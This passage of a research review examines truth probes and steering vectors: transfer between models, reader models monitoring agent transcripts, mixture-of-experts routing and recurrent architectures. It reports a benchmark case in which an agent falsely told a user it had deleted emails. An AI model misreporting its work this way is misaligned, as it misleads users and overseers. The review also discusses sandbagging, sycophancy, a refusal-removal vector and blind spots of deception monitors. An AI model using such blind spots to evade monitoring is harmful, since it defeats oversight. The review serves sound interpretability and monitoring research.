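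Steering was measured by how far it raised the true answer's log-probability relative to that of the most likely false answer. To make the comparison fair, the strength of each vector was set so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In the table, 100% means that the converted direction works as well as the target model's own.

| From → to | Probe: above-chance AUROC kept | Steering: effect kept |
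|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% |

If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a converted probe that keeps 81% to 91% of the part above 0.5 scores about 0.87 to 0.92. AUROC makes the loss look smaller than it is, because it changes little when two groups are already well separated. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also estimated the gap between the average scores of true and false answers in standard deviations. By that measure, converted probes kept 65% to 79% of the gap across truthfulness and sentiment, the other concept in this comparison. For truthfulness, probes still transferred better than steering vectors in all six pairs.

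Transfer mostly failed when a probe was converted with the rule for steering vectors, or a steering vector with the rule for probes. Truth probes converted into Gemma with the steering-vector rule kept only 10% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC, compared with 88% and 89% under the correct rule. Gemma's steering vector, converted with the probe rule, had almost no effect in Qwen and a slight effect in the wrong direction in Llama.

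Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. The maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 26% on TruthfulQA answers. The probes still worked, so the part of the activations that the maps could predict must have contained much of the information about truth.

The type of map may matter too. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) moved concept directions from a Gemma model to a Llama model with an orthogonal map, which can rotate and reflect a space but not stretch it. Steering with these directions scored 5.6 points below native steering on average, while maps from ordinary linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results. Sadeghi and Becker's orthogonal map converted truth probes about as well as their regression maps did, but they didn't test it for steering.

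A shift in log-probability also doesn't necessarily change which answer a model gives. In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the same models to answer "I don't know" to trivia questions and measured their actual responses. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, converted vectors increased "I don't know" responses by 30% to 79% as much as the native vector did. The models may therefore also share a usable direction for uncertainty, though converting the vector again weakened its effect.

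### From small models to larger ones

Those three models are similar in size. Researchers hope that a vector from a small, cheap model could control a much larger one, but most tests of this have used models from the same family and behaviours other than truthfulness.

Huang and colleagues moved a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B. The vector made at most 54% of outputs harmful in the small model but up to 88% in the larger one, the same as the 7B model's own vector. They fitted the map between the two models on texts about harmfulness, which may again partly explain the match.

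Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on about ten million tokens of general text. A vector for removing refusals, converted with this map, worked about as well as one found directly in the larger model, although they scored only 15 responses at each steering strength. The converted and native vectors also shifted the larger model's answers by similar amounts on most of the multiple-choice tasks from Tan and colleagues. Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models that share a tokenizer and training data, and they leave open how large a gap in size a linear map can bridge. They report that *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on nonlinear maps and found mixed or negative results for linear ones.

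One limit on transfer is the difference in activation size. An activation has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so a linear map from the smaller model to the larger one can reach at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. If the 9B model represents truth partly outside the subspace the map can reach, the converted vector lacks that part.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured this kind of loss by running the early layers of one Gemma model and finishing the computation in the other. Starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model raised the average prediction error per token from the 9B model's normal 2.36 to 3.28. Starting in the 9B model and finishing in the 2B model raised it only from the 2B model's normal 2.52 to 2.73.

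They also found that probes transferred more consistently than steering vectors. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter version as a probe trained on that model. Steering vectors that make a model answer in another language transferred well from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B for some languages and poorly for others.

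Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested transfer across the largest size gap, from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B. Their vectors changed how often a model proposed harmful actions with software tools, such as filtering out job applicants from poor areas. The vector converted from the 8B model raised the rate by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 76.8 points for a native 70B vector applied at twice the nominal strength.

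A control vector computed from shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.5 points at the same strength as the converted vector. The converted vector's 27.5-point rise is therefore poor evidence that the conversion preserved the specific direction the 8B model had learned. A test of truthfulness on a large model would need the same control.

Even a perfect conversion would save little work for truth probes. Fitting the map between models already requires activations from the target model, and a statement's truth doesn't depend on which model reads it, so researchers could use the same labelled statements to train a probe directly on the target. Conversion has more potential for deception probes, whose labels depend on what the model does, because a model that rarely lies provides few examples for training. No experiment described here tested that use.

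### Using one model to read another's text

Researchers can avoid the conversion step by feeding one model's output into a second, open model, called a reader model, and applying a probe to the reader's activations. This requires only the first model's text, so it works even when that model's developers keep its parameters private. The August 2026 replication in effect tested this method, since its small models all read responses from Llama-3.3-70B.

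*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested whether probes could detect invented names, dates and citations in text written by other models. The researchers trained a probe for each of five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and used each model with its probe to check text from all five. They also trained small additions to each model's parameters, which made these probes more powerful than linear ones. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text.

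Larger readers did better, although their probes also had more trainable parameters. Text from smaller models was easier for every reader to check than text from larger ones. The researchers suggest that a small reader may lack the knowledge needed to classify a larger model's correct claim as correct.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Its benchmark has 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, each with some pressure to mislead the user, such as an order from an authority or a corrupted file. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit without deleting any emails, but told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of what had happened.

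Zhang and colleagues then replayed Gemini agents' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from a different developer, and fitted logistic regressions to its activations at layer 27. A transcript's score was the highest score of any token the agent wrote. For falsification (an explicit claim that the record contradicts), the AUROC was 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts.

| False-alarm rate per neutral turn | False reports caught |
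|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a monitor needs one, and its catch rate is very sensitive to that choice. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 37 cases. When Zhang and colleagues added probes for concealment and evasive wording, the AUROC fell to 0.943 and the catch rate at the 2% threshold fell to 35.9%. That combined test had only two more positive transcripts, so it provides almost no evidence about lies of omission.

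### What a reader cannot see

A model reading an agent's transcript can detect that a report contradicts an earlier error message, because both are in the text. It has no access to what the agent represented as true, so it cannot distinguish a misreading of the message from a lie. The falsification label also applies whether or not the agent knew its claim was false. The probe therefore detects claims that contradict the transcript, which may or may not be dishonest.

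Sandbagging shows the difference most clearly. Suppose one model can't work out the answer to a chemistry question and picks option B, while another can work out that the answer is C but deliberately picks B. If neither explains its choice, their transcripts are identical, so every reader must give them the same score. A probe on the writing model's own activations could in principle tell them apart.

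The same limit applies to any fact or motive the agent leaves out of the text. If an agent invents a plausible excuse for a delay, the text may contain no contradiction. A larger model reading the text may have more factual knowledge, but it still cannot recover what the agent believed when it wrote the excuse.

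## What changes when the model is a mixture of experts?

Truth probes work on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models much as they do on dense ones, but steering can also fail because a vector added to an activation can change which experts process the token. A method that prevents these routing changes raised TruthfulQA scores in six MoE models, though its experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from preventing them. Other methods change the routing on purpose. One slightly improved factual accuracy, but the rest either were not tested for truthfulness or damaged the model's other abilities.

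### How a steering vector can change the route

The router in an MoE layer is a matrix, R, with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the activation, h, gives each expert a logit:

z = R·h

A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

output = Σ p_i · Expert_i(h), summed over the top k experts

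Many models rescale the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1. Some also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the logits.

Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only one of them (k = 1). The router's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a token's activation is h = (1, 0, 0). The logits are 1 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and expert 1 processes the token. Adding the steering vector (0, 1, 1) changes the activation to (1, 1, 1) and the logits to 1 and 1.4, so the token now goes to expert 2, although the researcher meant to change the input to expert 1. If the layer ran both experts, both would still process the token, but expert 2's weight would rise from 0.45 to 0.60.

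Some changes to an activation have no effect on the router. Both rows in the example have a zero in third place, so the third entry never affects the logits. The steering vector therefore splits into a part that the router responds to, (0, 1, 0), and a router-invisible part, (0, 0, 1). Adding only the invisible part gives (1, 0, 1), and the logits stay at 1 and 0.8. For any router, the invisible part of a vector u is:

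u_invisible = u − QQᵀu

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the router's rows. A router with 8 experts responds to changes in at most 8 dimensions, and one with 128 experts to changes in at most 128. Activations usually have thousands of entries, so changes in most of the space don't affect the router. But the truth direction could lie partly in the dimensions that do affect it, and removing that part would weaken the vector.

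### Steering without changing the route

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, steer MoE models with only the router-invisible part of a vector. This keeps the logits unchanged at the layer where they add it, but later layers can turn the change into one that their own routers respond to. They therefore also run the model without steering, save the activation that each protected router normally receives, h⁰, and correct the steered activation, h':

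corrected activation = h⁰ + invisible part of (h' − h⁰)

Suppose a later router has the same rows as in the example, and steering has changed its input from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.7, 0.5). Without a correction, the logits would be 0.9 and 1.14, and the token would switch experts. The correction keeps only the change in the third entry, giving (1, 0, 0.5), so the logits return to 1 and 0.8. The extra unsteered run adds computation.

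Zhang and colleagues argue that steering should not change the routing, because routing depends mostly on the topic. They compared the routing of coding and translation requests with and without a prefix that induces the model to refuse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the routing probabilities with and without the prefix was 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation, compared with 0.41 between coding and translation. Different responses to the same request can therefore use nearly the same experts. However, none of these comparisons involved true and false answers.

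The truthfulness test used 200 TruthfulQA questions to build the vectors and another 200 to measure MC1. For each of the first 200, it used the benchmark's best answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The table compares no steering, RepE (a standard PCA-based method designed for dense models) and two kinds of vector with routing protection.

| Model | Parameters used per token / total | Experts chosen / total | No steering | RepE | Difference of means, protected | Best method, protected |
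|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.4B / 15.7B | 6 / 64, plus 2 shared | 43.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12.9B / 46.7B | 2 / 8 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 42.5 | 59.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6.6B / 42.0B | 2 / 16 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 2.4B / 7.6B | 2 / 16 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3B / 30.5B | 8 / 128 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.6B / 21.0B | 4 / 32 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
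| Average | | | 41.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 58.6 |

The method with the best average result improved every model, by 12.5 to 23.5 points. The size of the gain does not follow the number of experts per layer. It was 20 points in both Mixtral, which has 8, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 66.

This method, called AffineGaussian, starts from the difference of means and adjusts it for how much true and false answers vary in each direction. Suppose the difference is (1, 1). False answers have variances of 4 and 1 along the two entries, and true answers have a variance of 1 along both. Dividing by the standard deviations for false answers gives (0.5, 1), and multiplying by those for true answers doesn't change the result. Rescaling to the original length gives (0.63, 1.26). The first entry is now smaller than the second because false answers vary more than true ones along it. The entries of real activations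 are also correlated, so the full method uses covariance matrices instead of separate variances.

### How much comes from protecting the routing?

Most of the gain depends on the choice of vector. With routing protection, the difference-of-means vector raised the average score by 5.5 points, and replacing it with AffineGaussian added another 12.1. The protected difference-of-means vector scored 4.3 points higher than RepE, but the two methods differ in their vectors as well as in protection.

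One protected vector is a closer match to RepE. It keeps only the part of the difference of means that lies along the activations' main principal components, and it averaged 43.8, just 1.6 points above RepE. This suggests that protecting the routing achieves little when the vector is weak.

Protection could still be essential for the best vector, because a vector with a larger effect may also disrupt the model's routing more. In a test on another behaviour, holding the routing fixed restored much of the steering effect lost on Mixtral. The appendix compares steering with and without protection, but not for truthfulness. To separate the effect of protection from that of the vector, researchers would need to run each vector on TruthfulQA with and without protection, ideally with a control that removes the same number of random dimensions.

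Testing AffineGaussian on dense models would also help. RepE barely improved these MoE models, but the router may not be the reason, since ordinary single-layer steering with PCA vectors also failed on two dense Qwen2.5 models in the MASK experiments of Góral and colleagues. If AffineGaussian also raised scores by 17 points on dense models, most of its benefit would be unrelated to the experts.

The ranking of the vectors also differs from earlier results. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B, the difference of means worked better than probe weights. In Zhang and colleagues' MoE experiments, protected vectors from probe weights averaged 51.5, five points above the protected difference of means. The architecture, the routing protection or the measure could explain this. Li and colleagues scored written answers, while Zhang and colleagues scored only multiple choice. Steering strength may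 also matter. Zhang and colleagues report one strength for each kind of vector, which they chose on a different behaviour, so they did not inflate the gains by tuning on TruthfulQA. However, the chosen strengths may have suited some vectors better than others.

They did not measure what truthfulness steering did to the models' other abilities. A related experiment on editing facts gives reason for caution, because protecting the routing did not confine a vector's effects to the intended fact. Zhang and colleagues used CounterFact, a set of factual statements with false replacements, and built vectors to make each model prefer the false version. With AffineGaussian, the average success rate rose from 16.8% to 96.3%, but the models' preference for the correct answer to a related question fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. RepE succeeded in only 28.8% of cases but preserved 68.8% of the related facts.

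### Choosing different experts

The opposite approach leaves the activation alone and changes which experts run. Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that some factual errors occur because the router scores the expert that stores a rare fact too low. They note that DoLa and inference-time intervention cannot recover information from experts that never ran. They also state that researchers had validated earlier methods only on dense models, but SLED had already raised scores on two versions of Mixtral.

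Their method, counterfactual routing, first measures how useful each expert is. On about 1,000 tokens of general text, it selects the tokens that the model predicts badly, removes one active expert at a time and records how much worse the prediction gets. This gives each expert an impact score, which the method rescales to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. When the model later generates text, the method ranks experts by:

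score = router probability + 0.1 × impact

For example, an expert with a router probability of 0.20 and an impact of 0.1 scores 0.21. One with a probability of 0.15 and an impact of 0.9 scores 0.24 and overtakes it.

The method also gives more experts to layers that seem to matter more for hard tokens, and fewer to the others. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally runs 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all. The method keeps that total about the same but gives 16 experts to a layer with twice the average importance.

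Hu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 3.1% across TruthfulQA, FACTOR and TriviaQA. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B, and the RARE experiments also used all three. The method needs no labelled true and false answers, so it is easy to refit. But a token can be hard to predict for reasons other than a missing fact, such as an unusual choice of words, so a high impact score does not prove that an expert stores facts.

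*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found, in four MoE models, that the trained router does not always pick a good route. Training scores only the experts that ran, so it provides no direct information about whether others would have done better. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, updating only the last layer's router changed success rates on competition mathematics.

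Counterfactual routing is consistent with the case for protecting the route during steering. It favours experts that have helped on hard tokens, whereas a steering vector changes experts as a side effect, with no check that the new ones are better. A researcher could use both by first choosing better experts and then steering without disturbing that choice.

### Faithful to the document, true or not

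SteerMoE, a method from Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, switches experts on or off according to how often they run in two contrasting situations. To find experts linked to using a supplied document, the researchers gave models the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. For each expert, they compared the share of question tokens that the router sent to it:

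difference = share with the document − share without it

An expert that runs on 30% of tokens with the document and 12% without it has a difference of 0.18. SteerMoE switches on the experts with the largest positive differences by raising their scores just above the layer's highest. It switches off those with the largest negative differences by lowering their scores just below the layer's lowest.

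The table gives the percentage of answers faithful to the document before and after steering. The last row is a reading test that serves as a control.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Document lacks the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| False information (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
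| False information (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| False information (MQuake) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Ordinary reading questions | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

Switching experts clearly changes behaviour here, including in a model with 120 billion parameters, while the control scores stay about the same. But faithfulness to a document is different from truthfulness, and three of the five faithfulness tests reward false answers. In one example, the document says Google developed the iPod. Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" afterwards, which counts as an improvement. The two tests with contradictory or incomplete documents come closer to measuring honesty, because the model has to acknowledge that the text does not settle the question.

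The same experts might therefore help truthfulness when a document is reliable and harm it when the document is wrong. Steering in the opposite direction would make a model rely more on what it learned in training, which helps only if it learned the right answer.

### Sycophancy and the cost of each kind of edit

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, compared changing the route with editing activations on a behaviour closer to dishonesty. They studied sycophancy in three open MoE models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and IBM's Granite. Each question had two possible answers, and a user either stated an opinion that favoured one of them or stated none. The researchers measured how far the opinion moved the model:

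shift = (logit of the user's answer − logit of the other answer) with the opinion − the same difference without it

If the user's answer leads by 2.0 with the opinion and by 0.5 without it, the shift is 1.5. If the model already preferred the user's answer and the opinion does not change the lead, the shift is 0, so agreement alone does not count as sycophancy.

FARE, an existing method, changes the route by lowering the router's weights for experts linked to the user's opinion. It removed 39% of the shift in OLMoE, 23% in Qwen and 41% in Granite. It also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to between 68% and 85% of its original level.

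The other methods edited the outputs of parts of the model that seemed to carry the shift, such as attention heads and individual experts. Constant subtraction removes the same amount of the opinion direction every time. Conditional subtraction removes an amount proportional to how much of that direction is present:

o' = o − c(o·d)d

Here o is the component's output, d is the opinion direction with length 1, and c is the strength. Suppose one output has 3 units of d and another has 0.1. With c = 1, conditional subtraction reduces both to 0. A constant subtraction of 2 units would leave 1 in the first output and push the second to −1.9. This would disturb an answer that the opinion had barely affected. The third method trains a gate to decide how strongly to intervene.

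Each cell in the table gives percentages for OLMoE, Qwen and Granite, in that order. The last three columns give the share of the original score that remained, so 100 means no change.

| Method | Shift removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42, 31, 38 | 72, 65, 75 | 92, 93, 99 | 101, 98, 93 |
| Conditional subtraction | 77, 87, 60 | 100, 92, 103 | 86, 85, 80 | 102, 86, 66 |
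| Trained gate | 90, 63, 32 | 115, 111, 115 | 82, 85, 89 | 98, 96, 96 |

Conditional subtraction removed more sycophancy than FARE or constant subtraction in all three models. Hassani and colleagues emphasise that it also preserved GSM8K performance better. However, it lowered MMLU scores more than constant subtraction did in all three models, and it cut Granite's TruthfulQA score by a third. Reducing sycophancy can therefore make a model less truthful by another measure. The trained gate avoided most of the TruthfulQA loss but removed only 32% of the shift in Granite.

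The search found five experts that carried the shift in OLMoE and six in Granite, but none in Qwen. Qwen has shared experts that run on every token, so comparing which experts the router selects cannot detect them. Conditional subtraction still removed 87% of Qwen's shift, so edits can change a behaviour even when no particular routed expert seems responsible for it.

The tests covered only multiple-choice answers, and the methods edited activations only at the token where the model chose an option. The results do not show whether a model would remain less sycophantic over several paragraphs.

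### What routing controls

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested directly what happens when routing changes. They recorded which experts a set of related words was most often routed to at each layer, then raised those experts' router logits while Qwen3-30B-A3B generated text. At the first layer where they did this, the input to the experts was unchanged, so any effect had to start with the choice and weighting of experts.

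Changing which experts processed a token had a large effect on the text's format. In Python code, a colon after a variable name usually comes before a data type. Sending this colon through the experts that usually handle colons in clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%. Sending it through random experts lowered the share to 2%.

The results for topics were different. The researchers built a route from Chinese words about religion and applied it to neutral English prompts. This raised the probability of English religious words about sevenfold, but only from 0.0012 with random experts to 0.0083, and the generated text hardly changed. A route for money made money words 3.6 times as probable as with random experts, but they appeared no more often in the generated text.

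Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats persist because they reinforce themselves. Once a model has written one digit, it is more likely to write another. Rerouting only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and rerouting the first four raised it to 60%. A single word about religion may not affect later words in the same way.

The study did not compare true answers with false ones, but its results still matter for truthfulness methods because they show that a change in next-token probabilities may not change the generated text. A routing method that improves multiple-choice scores might therefore improve written answers very little.

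The effects also varied between models. The religion route raised the probability of religious words to 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times in OLMoE, but lowered it to a fifth of that level in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The format effect did not appear in OLMoE at first. OLMoE does not rescale its chosen experts' weights to add up to 1, so raising one expert's logit increased the total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. With the total held at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 4% to 28%. The same router change can therefore have different effects in two MoE models, even if their experts do the same things.

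This study also gave the target expert much more weight than normal routing would. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top expert usually has a weight of about 0.42, but the added logit raised the target expert's weight to 0.96. Removing a single expert the model had chosen on its own had no clear effect on religious words or clock times, perhaps because the other experts compensated.

Distinguishing missing knowledge from dishonesty may reconcile these results. If a model gives a false answer because the expert that stores the fact did not run, changing the route, as counterfactual routing is meant to do, could help. If the model represents the fact but agrees with the user instead, the right experts may already have run, and editing their outputs is more promising. The sycophancy results fit this distinction, but no study has tested it directly by comparing the two kinds of error in one model.

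### Truth probes on MoE models

Truth probes need no changes to work on an MoE model, but it is less clear which measure of model size to use when predicting their accuracy. Wu and Wei used a million labels to fit last-token probes to five MoE models, and compared two of the models with the scaling laws for dense models from the same families. The table gives the probes' error (1 − AUROC).

| Model | Measured error | Predicted for a dense model of its total size | Predicted for a dense model of its active size |
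|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

In these names, the number before "B" is the total number of parameters in billions, and the number after "A" is how many billions are active for each token. Both errors fall between the two predictions. According to the laws, truth would be as readable in a dense model with about 13 billion parameters as it is in the Qwen model, and a dense model would need about 15 billion to match the Gemma model. By ratio, both figures are closer to the total size than to the active size.

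These equivalent sizes are rough. Dense models in the two families deviate from their family's scaling law by up to 0.012 and 0.018 respectively. With an error of that size, the equivalent size could be anywhere from 8 to 26 billion parameters for the Qwen model and from 9 to 29 billion for the Gemma model. The upper end of the Gemma range exceeds that model's total parameter count. The Qwen prediction for the total size is also extrapolated from models of up to 9 billion parameters.

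It is much clearer that active size alone is a poor guide. Both models had about half the error expected of a dense model that uses as many parameters per token. This would make sense if the experts that do not run on a given token store facts about other subjects, so that across many statements the model can draw on more facts than a dense model of its active size.

The other three models have no dense relatives for comparison. Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B had an error of 0.092, Nemotron-3 Nano 30B-A3B had 0.058, and Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B had 0.070. All three have about 3 billion active parameters, and Kimi-Linear, which has the most total parameters, had the highest error. Neither the active nor the total parameter count therefore predicts the error across families. Wu and Wei leave open which count belongs in the scaling law.

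### Probing inside an expert

Researchers can also probe the experts themselves. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*) tested whether single neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in dense models. They selected the 1 to 64 neurons whose average activation differed most depending on whether a concept was present, then fitted a probe to those neurons alone. If a probe on a single neuron works well, that neuron represents the concept cleanly.

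Across 12 models and 58 concepts, single-neuron probes scored much higher in MoE experts than in dense models, and many came close to their best possible score. Probes on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, scored higher than probes on the dense OLMo-7B. Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128, ahead of Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

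The comparison gives MoE models two advantages. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in any layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while a dense model has one network per layer, so the MoE model has many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, and the router may have filtered out many of the difficult cases.

The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, code, the typesetting language LaTeX and features of ordinary text, but not truth or deception. Herbst and colleagues also found that experts tend to specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in whole subjects. Truth applies to statements of every kind, so there may be no single expert that specialises in it in the same way.

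Even if an expert contained a clean truth neuron, that neuron would be hard to use as a monitor. If Qwen3-30B-A3B spread tokens evenly, each expert would process only 6% of them, and the last token of most statements would go to other experts. A probe on the residual stream can read every token. Reading several experts together might also avoid this problem, and *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) is evidence that mixture-of-experts blocks are worth probing for false output.

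### The size of the tested models

The tests of truthfulness on MoE models used small ones. The largest in the RARE experiments was Mixtral, with 46.7 billion parameters, and the largest that Wu and Wei probed for truth was Kimi-Linear, with 48 billion. The SteerMoE experiments included GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion parameters, but tested it for faithfulness and other behaviours, not truthfulness. Hu and colleagues describe TeleChat3, a series of MoE models that goes beyond one trillion parameters, more than 20 times Mixtral's size. Cooney and colleagues studied deception probes in models of up to a trillion parameters, but did not steer them.

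The tested models also differ in how sparse they are. Mixtral uses more than a quarter of its parameters for each token. According to *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters per token, or 4%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer.

Having more experts can increase the number of dimensions a steering vector must avoid to leave routing unchanged, from at most 8 in each Mixtral layer to as many as 256 in each Qwen3.6-35B-A3B layer. If a router had as many independent rows as the activation has entries, any nonzero steering vector would change the router's scores.

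## Do the methods carry over to recurrent, hybrid and multi-stream models?

Probes work about as well on recurrent and hybrid models as on transformers. Steering works on them too, although in the closest comparison its effects were somewhat weaker in a recurrent model than in a transformer. No published study appears to have tried a probe or a steering vector on a model with multiple residual streams, where "add a vector to the residual stream" could mean several different things.

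### What a recurrent state changes

Attention in a transformer can look up every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent model instead compresses what it has processed into a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token. In simplified form:

new state = a × old state + b

Here b is what the current token contributes, and a sets how much of the old state remains. If a is 0.9 at every token, a value that enters the state as 1 shrinks to 0.35 after ten more tokens. The two best-known designs are Mamba and RWKV. In Mamba, the update depends on the input, so the model can keep some information far longer. RWKV uses linear attention, which replaces the lookup over earlier tokens with a running summary of this kind.

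Both designs still have a residual stream, so ordinary probes and steering vectors need no changes. The recurrent state is a second place to read or edit, and one edit there can affect many later tokens. Methods that target attention heads are harder to transfer. The original form of inference-time intervention cannot run on Mamba, which has no attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists how recurrent states store and update information as a question that transformer studies have not addressed.

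### Steering recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether three findings from transformers also hold in Mamba and RWKV. The first was that contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method, can steer a model's behaviour. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal, and measured how much steering changed the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

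Their best-controlled comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer. The two models share a pretraining dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data. Steering changed Mamba's probabilities by at most 0.15 (for survival instinct) and BTLM's by at most 0.20 (for hallucination). Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many behaviours, and sycophancy hardly changed in either model.

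At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-v5 also responded less to steering than Llama-2-7B-Chat on some behaviours, but more predictably. In Llama, stronger steering sometimes had a smaller effect. This pair is less well matched, because Llama-2-7B-Chat had its own safety training, which alone could change how it responds to steering on refusal.

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their state is so compressed. They computed a second steering vector from the average difference between states instead of activations. This state vector worked in both recurrent models, but combining it with the activation vector added only a little, perhaps because the activation vector already alters the state as the model processes text. In one demonstration, the researchers added a state vector for "use French" only once, at the last token before RWKV's response, and the model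 wrote its whole story about a dog in French.

A later study, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), found a much larger benefit from editing both the residual stream and the recurrent state. In tests that steered models towards naming a chosen concept, joint edits raised success from 114 to 333 of 335 trials in Mamba-2, and from 130 to all 621 trials in Nemotron, a hybrid. In Mamba-3, however, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials and editing both never did, so a method can fail even on the next version of the same architecture.

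*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) multiplied selected parts of Mamba-130M's activations by a factor instead of adding a vector. The best factor raised accuracy by 1.5%. This is weak evidence because the researchers picked that factor from a range of 0.1 to 100.

None of these experiments measured TruthfulQA or MASK scores. The hallucination questions of Paulo and colleagues come closest to truthfulness.

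### Predictions from the middle layers

Layer-contrast decoding depends on useful predictions from earlier layers. Paulo and colleagues also studied these predictions in recurrent models by training a "tuned lens", which corrects each layer's activation with a fitted affine map before applying the output matrix. In Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model, the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

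The plain logit lens did much worse on Mamba's early layers. Like Gemma, the Mamba models use one matrix for both input and output, so an early layer mostly returns the token the model has just read. Anyone trying DoLa on Mamba should probably exclude the early layers.

Later layers may not offer much to contrast either. Billa applied the logit lens to Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B and found that, as in transformers, correct one-word answers were almost never the top prediction until roughly the last quarter of the model. Da Silva and colleagues attributed DoLa's failures to a similar late rise. Neither Billa nor Paulo and colleagues ran DoLa, so its effect on recurrent models is still unknown.

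### Finding the right answer in a model trained to be wrong

The third finding is the most relevant to truthfulness. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B on eleven classification tasks. The copies learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Paulo and colleagues then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A probe that tracked only the answer the model was about to give would do badly on this test, because that answer is often wrong with "Bob".

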